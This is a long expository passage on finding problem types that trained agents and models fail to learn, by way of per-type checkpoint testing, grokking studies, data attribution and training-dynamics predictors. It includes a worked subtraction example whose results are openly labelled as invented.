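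They tested it on 1,114 Python functions with six language models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, and compared it with an agent that chose its own questions and stopped when it was confident. The new method was more accurate with five of the models and less accurate with Ministral-8B. With ten starting examples, for instance, Olmo3-7B's accuracy rose from 11.3% to 33.2%. The best result, from Qwen2.5-32B, was 41.5%, so most functions remained unsolved. These models are small by current standards, and a stronger one would probably write better candidates.

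Some failures occurred because the model wrote no correct program, and many others because the method settled on a wrong one too early. For every model, the group with the most weight was right far less often than its weight implied. Chan and Cotterell proved that, with exact weights, the method returns a wrong program only if the model gave some wrong group more initial weight than the correct one, and the programs in that wrong group gave the correct answer to every question asked. If a model gave smaller-from-larger 60% of the weight after the easy subtractions, the method would stop before asking any questions. A stricter stopping rule would help in that case, but it would require more questions.

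### Whether users can spot the missing case

Users can also read a description of the agent's strategy and look for what it omits. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) tested a system of this kind with a racing game. The user drives a few demonstrations and types instructions such as "slow down before turns". A language model uses the instructions to decide which features of the track should affect steering and speed, and training on the demonstrations sets the exact numbers. The system then summarizes the strategy in English. The user can watch the agent drive from any starting position, add or remove instructions and demonstrations, and train it again.

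According to one summary, the agent aimed for a speed of 25 near a sharp corner, marked "border=1", and 85 elsewhere. The participant then used the same term in a new instruction to accelerate to maximum speed whenever "border" was below 0.4.

The study had 34 participants, 29 of them with little or no experience developing AI. Half used InterPReT, and the other half trained an ordinary neural network on demonstrations alone. Participants decided when to stop and could earn a bonus of up to $5 based on their agent's speed.

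On the training track with a normal start, the two groups' agents were about equally fast, with average speeds of 51.5 and 49.6. But the InterPReT agents were faster than the agents trained on demonstrations alone by about 8 on new tracks, 8 from unusual starting positions and 11 when the researchers added noise to the controls. They also needed 44% less demonstration data.

Participants didn't seem to notice this difference. When asked how well their agents would do on new tracks, the two groups gave similar ratings. The study didn't measure whether anyone found a missing case by reading the summary. It also didn't test the system with only the summary removed, so the instructions could account for all of the improvement.

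*ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that people can correct a faulty rule. The system helps programming teachers check AI-written feedback to students. When a teacher edits one message, the system infers a rule about when to make similar edits and shows which other messages the rule would affect. Sixteen instructors tried ValiAssist and a system that stated its rules in ordinary language. They corrected faulty rules with 77% accuracy using ValiAssist and 32% using the other system. This suggests that seeing what a recorded skill does in several cases may help someone check it more than reading it would.

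### How people choose examples

Better initial examples would leave fewer rules to separate. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) studied which examples people choose when teaching a computer a text pattern, such as "any number of 1s followed by a 0". The 30 participants each saw a target pattern and typed example strings until the system guessed the pattern or they gave up.

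The participants used two systems. One picked at random among the patterns that fit the examples, and the other was designed on the assumption that the user had chosen the examples to be informative. For instance, 0000 and 0010 fit both "ends in 0" and "any string of 0s and 1s". Someone who meant any string would probably have included one that ends in 1, so the second system favors "ends in 0". Half the participants could give only strings that matched the target, and the other half could also give strings that didn't.

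| Examples allowed | Random choice | Assumes informative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Matching strings only | 29 of 60 solved | 57 of 60 solved |
| Matching and non-matching strings | 58 of 60 solved | 59 of 60 solved |

The second system's success with matching strings alone shows that people choose informative examples, at least in this setting. With random choice, they mostly needed non-matching strings to rule out patterns that were too broad, and they found these strings hard to think of. When they could give both kinds, they started with a matching string in 87% of tasks.

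*Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) extended the idea to a much larger set of patterns by training a neural network on informative examples generated by other networks. This raised accuracy by 22.8 percentage points in a study with 11 participants and 340 patterns.

In both studies, participants saw the exact target and the system's latest guess, so they could choose the next example to correct it. Someone who records 20 subtractions in advance can't do this. Assuming that those examples are informative could even mislead the system. If a teacher starts with easy problems, the system might conclude that the task doesn't include borrowing, since otherwise the teacher would have shown it.

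In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sena and Howard (2019) measured how well beginners' demonstrations cover a task. In one experiment, 30 people without a robotics background guided a robot arm through a small maze to teach it to reach a goal from anywhere in a starting area. They divided that area into 140 points and calculated the share from which the robot's learned path succeeded. Dividing this share by the number of demonstrations gives the teacher's *efficiency*. A teacher whose five demonstrations covered 105 points would score 0.75 / 5 = 0.15.

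Participants first taught the robot without feedback. In other conditions, they saw a map of the robot's predicted paths, with successes in green and failures in red. In one of these conditions, they also received simple rules for choosing the next demonstration. Across this experiment and another with 36 people, feedback and guidance improved efficiency by about 169% to 180%. Efficiency increases with wider coverage and with fewer demonstrations, so this improvement doesn't mean the robots could handle that many more starting points.

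The map could be made because a program could check whether each path stayed inside the maze and reached the goal. In most office tasks, no program can check the results, so the user has to judge them. Asking the user only about inputs on which the candidate rules disagree keeps the number of results to judge small.

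## Testing checkpoints by problem type while training runs

Users can test an agent on each problem type during training by running the tests on saved checkpoints. This can reveal a missing type early, when it is easier to fix. But a half-trained agent fails at many things it will later learn, so a score of zero may not mean that anything is wrong.

### What the average curve conceals

A *learning curve* shows an agent's score at successive checkpoints. If one problem type makes up 5% of the test, the agent's success rate on it can go from 0 to 100% while the average rises by only 5 points. The average stays flat if gains on one type cancel losses on another. A separate curve for each type shows when the agent learns to solve that type, whether the agent is still improving, and whether it later loses the ability.

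*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a language model whose validation loss fell smoothly while its performance on phrases changed abruptly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such changes without specifying them in advance. They trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, and recorded its loss on 5,000 answer digits every 20 steps. When they grouped the digits by the shape of their loss curves, the groups matched positions in the answer, such as units or tens. None matched carrying, as carries made up at most 51% of any group. They found a group that was 97% carries only after also splitting each change in loss by the direction in which training had moved the model's weights.

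Defining types from the problems themselves is therefore safer than relying on the loss curves to reveal them. Even then, two types can have curves that are hard to tell apart, as digits with and without a carry did in this model.

### Which sub-cases models learn first

Other arithmetic models clearly learn the easy cases first. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on five-digit addition for 5,000 steps of 64 problems each. They plotted separate loss curves for digits that need only a plain sum, digits that receive a carry, and digits that receive a carry and pass one on. In 258 + 367, for example, the tens column receives a 1 from the units and passes a 1 to the hundreds. The loss fell fastest on plain sums, followed by simple carries. The curve for digits that receive a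 carry and pass one on was much noisier.

Their earlier paper, *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows the order more clearly. It trained a transformer to multiply five-digit numbers by a single digit. The model first learned products that produce no carry, then products that do, and finally cascades, where one carry causes another. Its loss on using carries plateaued until it could calculate them accurately. A user who tested the model during that plateau would have found that it multiplied correctly only when nothing carried, which looks the same as edge-case overfitting even though the model was about to learn to carry.

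*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such orders arise because a model first adopts shortcuts that use only a few of the input digits, and adds digits when those shortcuts stop reducing its errors. The last digit of 27 × 38 depends only on the 7 and the 8. The first digit of a product is easy to guess from the leading digits of the two factors, but a middle digit depends on several products and their carries. Deng, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on multiplication of three- to five-digit numbers. Accuracy was above 95% on the first and last digits but fell to about 10% in the middle, which is no better than guessing. These results fit the explanation well, but they show accuracy by position after training, so the claim that models start with shortcuts that use fewer digits and move to ones that use more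 is mostly an inference.

The easiest sub-case for a model may not be the one a teacher would expect. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters on a million sums of four numbers below 1,000. People start such a sum with the units, but the model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. The order was the same when the model wrote its answers backwards, when Zhao and colleagues scaled it up to 100 million parameters, and when they fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a pretrained model with a billion parameters.

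Their explanation is that the thousands digit offers partial credit. A large hundreds digit in any of the four numbers makes a large total more likely, so the model can improve its guess before it can add. Knowing one number's units digit gives no information about the units digit of the total. Once the model can predict the carry from the tens column to the hundreds, each tens digit becomes informative about the tens digit of the answer, and so on down to the units.

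One experiment replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random one. After hundreds of thousands of steps, the model was still mostly guessing the lower digits. It also failed to learn them when the answers were correct but training ignored errors in the thousands digit. So a model can fail at one sub-case because it has not learned another that seems unrelated.

Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, found that models adding two numbers learned the units digit fastest. One likely reason is that two units digits have only 100 combinations, while four have 10,000. The order depends on the task, so a user can't safely predict it from how people learn.

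A model can also get temporarily worse at a problem type it had been learning. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to decide which of two four-digit numbers was larger first learned to compare the thousands digits. Around step 200, it began to learn when to answer "equal", and its errors rose again on pairs that differed only in the thousands digit, presumably because the other three digits matched. It later learned to handle both cases. A user who saw only the checkpoint at step 200 might have concluded that training was damaging the model.

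### When waiting helps

The best-known case of late learning is *grokking*, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. A network gets nearly all its training examples right but fails on new ones, and then, often much later, its accuracy on new examples rises to nearly 100%.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, explain it as a race between memorising the examples and learning the rule. Their task was division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime $p$. With $p = 7$, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which wraps around to 3. They trained small transformers on half of all the pairs for a given prime and tested them on the other half, with ten random seeds for each model size. They measured the delay as

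$$\Delta E = \max(0,\ E_{\text{val}} - E_{\text{train}}),$$

where $E_{\text{train}}$ is the first pass through the data at which training accuracy reaches 99%, and $E_{\text{val}}$ the first at which accuracy on the test half reaches 98%.

The smallest models learned neither half. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule before they could memorise the examples, so there was no delay. Still larger models memorised first and learned the rule later. To time memorisation alone, Song and Ye gave the models random answers. If $f$ is the share of a model's storage capacity that the answers would fill, the number of passes needed was about

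$$12.07\, e^{11.11 f}.$$

This gives about 37 passes for $f = 0.1$ and 3,100 for $f = 0.5$. A larger model has a smaller $f$ on the same data, so it memorises sooner and is more likely to have a period when it looks as if it has only memorised. The two times cross at a model size that correlates with, but doesn't exactly match, the size at which delays begin.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports that language models with 35 to 130 million parameters also generally did well on grammar examples from their training data before they did well on new ones. On most of the datasets, the smallest model reached 80% on new examples earlier than the largest.

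However, grokking is weak evidence that an agent will eventually learn a problem type that nobody demonstrated. Song and Ye split the pairs at random, so their training half contained examples from across the task. An agent trained on 20 subtractions without borrowing can reach almost zero loss with the smaller-from-larger rule, and further training on the same examples provides no signal for learning to borrow.

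Even when the examples cover the whole rule, some rules take much longer to learn than others. So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, compared three rules that update a row of 20 cells, each 0 or 1. Each new cell depends on the old cell in the same place and its two neighbours. The model saw a starting row and had to write the next eight. They measured how much a model can predict from only some of the three old cells:

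$$G_k = 1 - \min_{|U| \le k} H(Y \mid X_U),$$

where $Y$ is the new cell, $X_U$ is a choice of at most $k$ old cells, and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. A value of 0 means that $k$ cells are no help, and 1 means that they settle the answer. All three rules have $G_3 = 1$.

| Rule | $G_1$ | $G_2$ | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | 0.094 | 0.75 | Learned quickly |
| Rule 90 (1 if the two neighbours differ) | 0 | 1 | Learned late from small datasets, and slowly from large ones |
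| Rule 150 (1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1) | 0 | 0 | Rarely learned before training ended |

In Rule 110, a single cell gives a small hint, and that seems to matter more than how briefly the rule can be stated. This comparison covers only three rules, but So and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by training on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones, which creates single-cell hints for Rule 90. With large datasets, the model then learned Rule 90 in far fewer steps, as measured on ordinary rows. Borrowing has similar hints, because a column with a 1 on top needs a borrow for eight of the ten possible bottom digits.

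They also found that more data can delay learning. On a task that involves scoring how well two short strings match, models reached high accuracy in the fewest steps at an intermediate dataset size. An agent given more demonstrations may therefore not learn each problem type by the same checkpoint as before. Their averages also leave out runs that never reached the target, so a rule that succeeds in only a few runs can seem faster to learn than it is.

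### Slow types and stuck types

The score on some problem types stays at zero however long training lasts. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) uses a theoretical model to separate fitting the training data, learning the useful feature and reaching a target accuracy on new data. With strong regularisation, which restrains how closely a model fits its data, the model never reaches the target, even in one case where it learns the useful feature.

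For example, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers without intermediate steps. The model soon learned the first digit and the last two digits of the answer, and later one more. It never learned the four in the middle, so it solved fewer than 1% of the problems. The demonstrations covered these digits, and training kept adjusting the model in response to its errors on them, but the loss stayed flat. A 12-layer model got stuck in the same way.

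The small model could represent the solution, however, because it learned the middle digits when Bai and colleagues also trained it to predict a running sum at each digit. They attribute its earlier failure to the need to combine information from distant digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this, because each step of school multiplication uses only two digits and a carry. It attributes the failure to how the calculation is laid out for the model. Both explanations suggest changing the form of the task instead of training for longer.

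Reversing the answer's digits is one such change. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, a model that wrote its answers in the usual order solved 91.2% of problems even with six attention heads (the components that look up other parts of the input), while one that wrote the units digit first solved 99.9%. Qiu and colleagues traced the difference to long chains of carries. But reversal doesn't always help, since Zhao and colleagues' addition model learned faster with the usual order.

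At a single checkpoint, a problem type the agent is learning slowly looks the same as one it is stuck on, and no test separates them with certainty. The most useful first check is whether the demonstrations include the type. If they don't, more training is unlikely to help. If they do, the agent may still be learning a skill the type depends on, as with carries, and waiting is reasonable while the curves for those skills are rising. If some seeds have learned the type, it is probably slow or unreliable to learn, not impossible. The agent is probably stuck if the demonstrations include the type, all other curves have levelled off, and every seed is still at zero.

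### A procedure for testing checkpoints

The user should make the main decisions before training, while there are no results to influence them.

1. List the problem types, and divide them into a working group, for testing during training, and a sealed group, for testing once at the end. Both should include types that the demonstrations leave out.
2. Fix the checkpoints and the number of problems per type. Include the model before any training, because a pretrained model may already handle a type and then lose it.
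3. Run complete rollouts on new problems of each working type. Step-level accuracy and validation loss can both improve while a type fails.
4. Train at least three copies with different random seeds. If half of all seeds learn a type, three copies will all miss it 12.5% of the time, and five copies 3% of the time.
5. Write down a stopping rule with a target for each demonstrated type and a maximum number of steps. One bad checkpoint shouldn't end a run.
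6. Choose the final agent, then open the sealed group.

Suppose a user trains a small network on 300 subtractions, 270 with no borrowing and 30 with one simple borrow. None requires borrowing across a zero, as in 403 − 128. The sealed group contains problems with two borrows and problems with four-digit numbers. Training stops when all three seeds solve at least 90 of 100 problems of each demonstrated type, or after 6,000 steps at the latest. The table shows invented results for one seed, with 20 problems per type. The last row weights the types 70:25:5, their relative frequency in the user's work.

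| Training steps | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 11 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One simple borrow | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| Borrow across a zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | 39% | 64% | 75% | 81% | 89% | 93% |

The average rises at every checkpoint, so it doesn't show that one type is failing. At 1,000 steps, the agent does almost equally badly on simple borrowing and borrowing across a zero. The demonstrations include simple borrowing, so the user has good reason to wait for it to improve, and by 3,000 steps the agent has nearly learned it.

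Small differences in such a table mean little. If an agent's true success rate on a type is $p$, its score on $n$ random problems has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.5$, that is 11 percentage points with 20 problems and 5 points with 100. The next table shows where about 95% of scores would fall.

| True success rate | 20 problems | 100 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0–20% | 5–16% |
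| 50% | 30–70% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 80–100% | 84–95% |

The rise in simple borrowing from 4 to 9 out of 20 between two checkpoints could be chance, but the rise from 1 to 18 could not. With 100 problems, the same rise from 20% to 45% would be too large to be chance. Twenty problems are also too few to show that an agent has begun to learn a type. An agent with a 5% chance of solving each problem will solve none of 20 problems 36% of the time, but none of 100 only 0.6% of the time.

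Testing three problem types at six checkpoints, with three seeds and 20 problems per type, takes 1,080 rollouts. That is trivial for arithmetic, but a robot that needs 30 seconds per attempt would take nine hours, or 45 hours with 100 problems per type. A sensible compromise is to use 20 problems per type at ordinary checkpoints and 100 before a decision.

At 3,000 steps, the user runs 100 problems of each type on each seed. All three seeds solve more than 90 of the simple borrows, so training stops. On borrowing across a zero, they solve 0, 0 and 1. An agent with a true success rate of 5% would solve one or fewer out of 100 less than 4% of the time, so the failure is real. This is the only problem type in the table that the user never demonstrated.

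### Why some types should stay sealed

Each time the user acts on a test result, the test influences the final agent, even if the agent never trains on a test problem. For example, the user might keep the best-scoring checkpoint or a setting change that helped, or record more demonstrations of a problem type the agent failed.

Part of the harm in choosing the checkpoint with the best score comes from chance, because the highest score among several equally good checkpoints is an overestimate. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on fresh problems of the same type corrects the score.

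The user has also fitted the training to the problem types in the working group, and testing on fresh problems of those types doesn't correct for this. Only tests on types that have influenced no decision can measure how the agent handles types the user never worked on.

Passing a small sealed group gives limited reassurance. An agent that would fail a fifth of all the types outside the working group would still pass two randomly chosen sealed types 64% of the time, and ten 11% of the time. The user can also use the sealed group only once. If the agent fails a sealed type and the user fixes the failure, that type joins the working group, and the next version needs new sealed types.

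### What to do about a failed type

If the demonstrations include a problem type, training longer makes sense while performance on that type, or on something it depends on, is still rising. The other types still need monitoring, since progress on one can temporarily set back another.

If the demonstrations don't include the problem type, the user should add some that do. In the subtraction example, the user would record problems such as 403 − 128 and train again. A small share can be enough. Tong and colleagues improved an agent's results on long routes by making about 1% of its training examples long ones. The user should vary everything else in the new recordings, so that borrowing across a zero doesn't always occur with the same top number, for example.

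Sometimes the right behaviour is already in the data, but other demonstrations push the agent towards the wrong one. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, present a way to find them. It uses *influence functions*, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less, without retraining the model. The user runs the trained policy $m$ times and sets $R_i = 1$ if rollout $i$ succeeds and $R_i = -1$ if it fails. The estimated effect of a demonstration $d$ on performance is

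$$\frac{1}{mH}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i\, A_i(d),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $A_i(d)$ estimates how much giving more weight to the steps of $d$ would raise the log-probability of the robot's actions in rollout $i$, added up over all those actions. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed rollouts more likely. The user removes the demonstrations with the lowest scores and retrains the policy.

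In Agia and colleagues' bookshelf experiment, a robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally otherwise. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but horizontal pulls occurred more often with a white background. When the background was white throughout testing, the policy often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, which made that book fall. It succeeded in only 44% of 25 rollouts.

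CUPID identified the horizontal pulls on a white background as the harmful demonstrations. After retraining on the rebalanced data, the policy succeeded in 21 of 25 rollouts (84%), up from 11. Chance variation between rollouts is unlikely to explain the increase, but differences between training runs could account for some of it, since each figure comes from a single checkpoint.

Demo-SCORE, an earlier method that learns to tell successful rollouts from failed ones, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book. The book was present in those rollouts, but the policy failed because it was following the background. A user who only looked at which problems failed could easily make the same mistake and record more demonstrations with stacked books, perhaps on the same white background.

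CUPID also works when every rollout fails. In another experiment, a robot had to tuck a bin under a receptacle. The robot slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations, and in the rest it picked the bin up and moved it first. The weight in the bin was then redistributed to make sliding unreliable. The policy always slid the bin and failed every time, while policies trained on data selected by CUPID succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts.

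The method needed 25 to 50 rollouts for its rankings to settle on two simulated tasks, and 50 to 100 on a harder one. Scoring a whole dataset takes about as much computing as training the policy, and the user still has to decide how many demonstrations to remove. On one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Removing demonstrations also can't teach a step that nobody recorded. The datasets in both robot experiments already contained the movement the robot needed, but an agent given only 20 subtractions that don't require borrowing won't learn to borrow from any subset of them.

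## Predicting the failure from training measurements alone

Testing by problem type requires problems of the missing type, and a user who never thought of borrowing has none. But every training run produces measurements that need no new problems, such as the loss, the size of each adjustment to the network, and the network's confidence in its answers. If these measurements differ between runs that end with a narrow rule and runs that don't, a program could use them to warn the user before anyone knows which problem type is missing.

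### A forecast from nine logged quantities

Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, tested this idea on small image classifiers trained to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Each training image also had a coloured pixel in the upper-left corner that indicated the correct group. To see whether a network relied on the pixel, Monin measured its accuracy on the images without the pixel.

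In many runs, accuracy with the pixel and accuracy without it rose together at first, and a lasting gap opened only later. Monin dated the failure from the first step where the two accuracies differed by more than 5 percentage points and also did so in at least 81 of the next 90 steps.

During training, Monin logged nine quantities at every step, all from images with the pixel:

| Group | Quantities |
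|---|---|
| Performance | Loss; accuracy |
| Outputs | Average confidence; average confidence when correct; entropy (how evenly the network divides its probability between the two answers) |
| Weights and gradients | Size of the weights; size of the gradient, which guides the next adjustment; change in the weights since the last step; change since the start |

For each quantity, a program calculated the current value and the mean, standard deviation and slope over the last 100 steps. A logistic regression used these 36 numbers to predict whether the failure would begin within 200 steps.

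Half the test cases came from the 200 steps before a failure and half from earlier in the same runs, so guessing would score 50%. The predictor scored 74% on held-out runs, and 72% and 71% on two further batches of runs. A predictor given only the step number scored 50%, so a tendency for failures to come at a particular time doesn't explain these scores. Without loss and accuracy as inputs, the predictor still scored 67% to 71%.

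The recent history made the most difference to false warnings, which Monin counted on runs where no lasting gap appeared.

| What the predictor used | Accuracy on balanced cases | Share of steps with a false warning |
|---|---|---|
| Current values | 61–63% | 75–82% |
| Means over the last 100 steps | 70–71% | 9–13% |
| All four summaries | 71–74% | 3% |

Even a 3% rate of false warnings could be a nuisance, because a full run of 12,000 steps would have about 350 steps with a false warning. If these are spread across runs, most healthy runs would set off an alarm at some point. Monin leaves the design of a practical alarm to later work.

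Monin trained the predictor on convolutional networks, and its accuracy fell to 58% on fully connected networks. A version that used only confidence and entropy did better, with 65% on the fully connected networks and 66% on the convolutional ones, probably because a probability means the same thing in any network. The version that used only weights and gradients scored 38%, worse than guessing. All the fully connected networks in the test eventually failed, so the false-warning rate for them is unknown.

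This is good evidence that training measurements can show signs of a failure before it appears in tests, but an agent's user would have trouble applying it. The predictor can make a forecast without using images that lack the pixel, but it learned from runs that Monin had labelled with such images. To build a similar predictor for missing problem types, someone would need many earlier runs in which they already knew which types had failed.

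Monin also left out runs that failed within the first 500 steps, because they had too little prior history. An agent trained on easy subtractions might resemble those runs. It could learn smaller-from-larger at once, without first learning a better rule, and then there would be no change to detect. The coloured pixel is also an irrelevant feature that predicts the answer perfectly, and the networks were tiny classifiers that took no sequence of actions.

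### Answers that settle early in the network

Monin's predictor forecasts a failure before it begins, while other methods look for signs that a network already relies on a shortcut. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) looked for these signs in a network's early layers, which tend to pick up simple features. At each layer, they classified an image by finding the training images with the most similar internal representations and taking their most common label. An image's *prediction depth* is the layer after which this classification stops changing.

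In one experiment, a network was trained on Japanese characters with a white patch whose position identified the character. Its average prediction depth was 1.06 layers, compared with 5.25 for a network trained without the patch. On characters without the patch, the first network scored about 8% and the second about 98%.

They also studied a real shortcut in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain in the image suggests the diagnosis. The trained network ranked a patient with a collapsed lung above a healthy one 94% of the time if the patient had a drain, but only 74% of the time otherwise. After one pass through the training data, the network's early layers already determined many of its answers, and maps of the image regions those layers responded to highlighted drains and other irrelevant details. In all their experiments, this warning sign appeared within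 two passes.

Murali and colleagues found that a shortcut did harm only if it was easier to learn than the intended feature. They trained networks on two stacked images, either of which gave the answer, and treated the top one as the shortcut. When they blanked out the top image after training, networks still scored at least 98% if it had been the harder one to classify, but only 50% to 69% if it had been the easier one.

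To use prediction depth as a warning, someone has to judge how hard the task should be. Radiologists find a collapsed lung difficult to spot, so answers that settle in the early layers are suspicious. But subtraction without borrowing is easy, so early answers would be expected there.

Comparing several networks avoids that judgement. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) measures how many dimensions a network uses to represent each category of image, and how efficiently it uses them to tell categories apart. Among networks with similar validation accuracy, low values suggest that a network will do worse on new classes of images. The measurement needs only familiar images. However, untrained networks also use many dimensions and generalise badly, so the comparison makes sense only between networks that have learned the training task about equally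 well. The comparison also can't help if every copy has learned smaller-from-larger.

### A measurement for robot policies

Early layers also matter in robot policies that follow the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction. Gerigk and colleagues blocked one source of information at a time, layer by layer, and found that images pushed the planned action towards the shortcut in early layers. In some models, later layers used the instruction to correct this. In models prone to shortcuts, the correction was weak or in the wrong direction. Grant, Zhao and Wang ran more than 25,000 rollouts on three models for *Not All Features Are Created Equal* and also found that vision dominates in such policies.

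Gerigk and colleagues turned this into a measurement that needs no rollouts. Suppose a policy has learned tasks A and B, each from its own viewpoint. They gave the policy an opening image from task B with the instruction for task A, and recorded its internal representation $h$ of the planned action. They then calculated the *action margin*,

$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert},$$

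where $c_{\text{task}}$ is the average representation for the instructed task in its usual setting, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ is the average for the task that normally goes with the image. A positive value means that the planned action is closer to the one that the viewpoint suggests.

Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint, the action margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the robot attempted the wrong task. A user could calculate the margin from existing recordings by swapping their instructions. But both tasks have to be possible in each image, and the user has to know that the instruction should decide between them. The swap would not reveal a missing step within one task.

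A related measurement, *language share*, compares how much the planned action changes when the instruction changes with how much it changes when the image changes. Gerigk and colleagues tracked it during training and found that in ordinary runs it rose too little or fell. It is less reliable when training is designed to raise it. When they added a penalty for attention to images, language share rose above 90% in every model they tested, but π0 still attempted the wrong task in 68% of the swapped trials.

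### Accuracy estimates without answers

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses a classifier's confidence to estimate its accuracy on inputs from real use whose correct answers are unknown. Suppose the classifier gets 80% of ordinary test cases right. The method finds the confidence level that 80% of the test cases exceed. If only 55% of the new inputs exceed that level, the estimated accuracy on them is 55%.

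On several standard image datasets, the estimate was off by an average of 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. Errors were larger when the new images showed subtypes of a familiar category that were absent from training, which is the test closest to a missing problem type. In four such tests, the best version of the estimate was off by an average of 7 to 18 points, compared with 4 to 10 points when the subtypes were the same as in training.

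The method depends on the network being less confident where it is wrong. A network that has learned to always subtract the smaller digit from the larger could be just as confident about 3 − 7 as about 7 − 3. The estimate would then be close to 100% on random three-digit subtractions, although the network would solve only 34% of them.

Agreement between networks can also be used to estimate their accuracy. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer on ordinary test images and on changed ones. When the two rates were plotted against each other, after a standard rescaling, the pairs often lay on a straight line. In those cases, the networks' accuracies lay on nearly the same line, so a user could estimate accuracy on changed images from agreement alone.

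For images with artificial fog, for example, the line for agreement predicts 88.3% accuracy for a network that scores 95% on ordinary images, while the line for true accuracy predicts 87.4%. The relation also held between checkpoints of a single training run, so a user could apply it during training.

The relation broke down for some collections, including images of cancer tissue and of wildlife. The agreement points didn't lie on a line for those collections either, so a user could tell from unlabelled images that the estimate was unreliable. That check wouldn't help if every copy had learned to subtract the smaller digit from the larger one, because the copies would agree on all problems, including those that need borrowing. Using disagreement to choose test problems is safer, since a person then supplies the answers.

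These estimates are most useful when inputs are plentiful but correct answers are hard to get. If an agent may be missing a whole type of problem, testing it on a few problems of each type with known answers is usually better, because the result doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. Both papers also deal mainly with classifiers, which give one answer per input, whereas an agent's early actions change what it sees later.

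### Internal signs of memorised movements

A robot policy's internal activity could also be used to tell whether it is repeating particular recordings. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, 2026) looked for such signs with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes this activity as a combination of a few features out of about two thousand.

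Some features corresponded to general parts of a task. One was active when the gripper was above an object and about to grasp it. When Swann and colleagues increased this feature, the robot hovered above the object without picking it up. Many other features were active mainly in one recording or a few similar scenes.

They labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand for each dataset, and trained a simple classifier to sort the rest. The classifier used four statistics, including the share of training recordings in which a feature was active and how long it stayed active. The table shows the results for one layer of each policy.

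| Policy and fine-tuning data | Features sorted | Classed as general |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 10 simulated tasks | 1,775 | 8 |
| π0.5, 40 simulated tasks | 2,044 | 32 |
| π0.5, a large collection of varied real scenes | 2,046 | 104 |

The difference between the two π0.5 policies suggests that varied data encourages general features. Swann and colleagues also applied the classifier to checkpoints, which requires no rollouts. The median probability that a feature was general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 steps to 0.181 after 30,000, then hardly changed. The median was 0.206 for a policy trained with a method that protects what the model learned earlier. They describe these results as weak support for using this score during training and call for a more rigorous test.

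Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, dispute the conclusion that most features are memorised. Swann and colleagues had averaged the policy's activity over all parts of the image and instruction before looking for features. Ahmed and colleagues kept the parts separate and used a fixed rule to match features with concepts such as "bowl grasped". They then checked the matches on recordings not used to choose them. Many matches held, some even on a task that no part of the method had seen. The share of memorised features depends heavily on the analysis, so no particular value can serve as a general danger level. Comparing the share across checkpoints with one fixed method is more defensible.

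Neither version would necessarily detect a sub-case rule. Swann and colleagues calculated their statistics on the fine-tuning recordings. In a network trained on easy subtractions, a feature for the difference between two digits, regardless of which is on top, would be active in all 20 demonstrations, so it would look general even though it belongs to the wrong rule.

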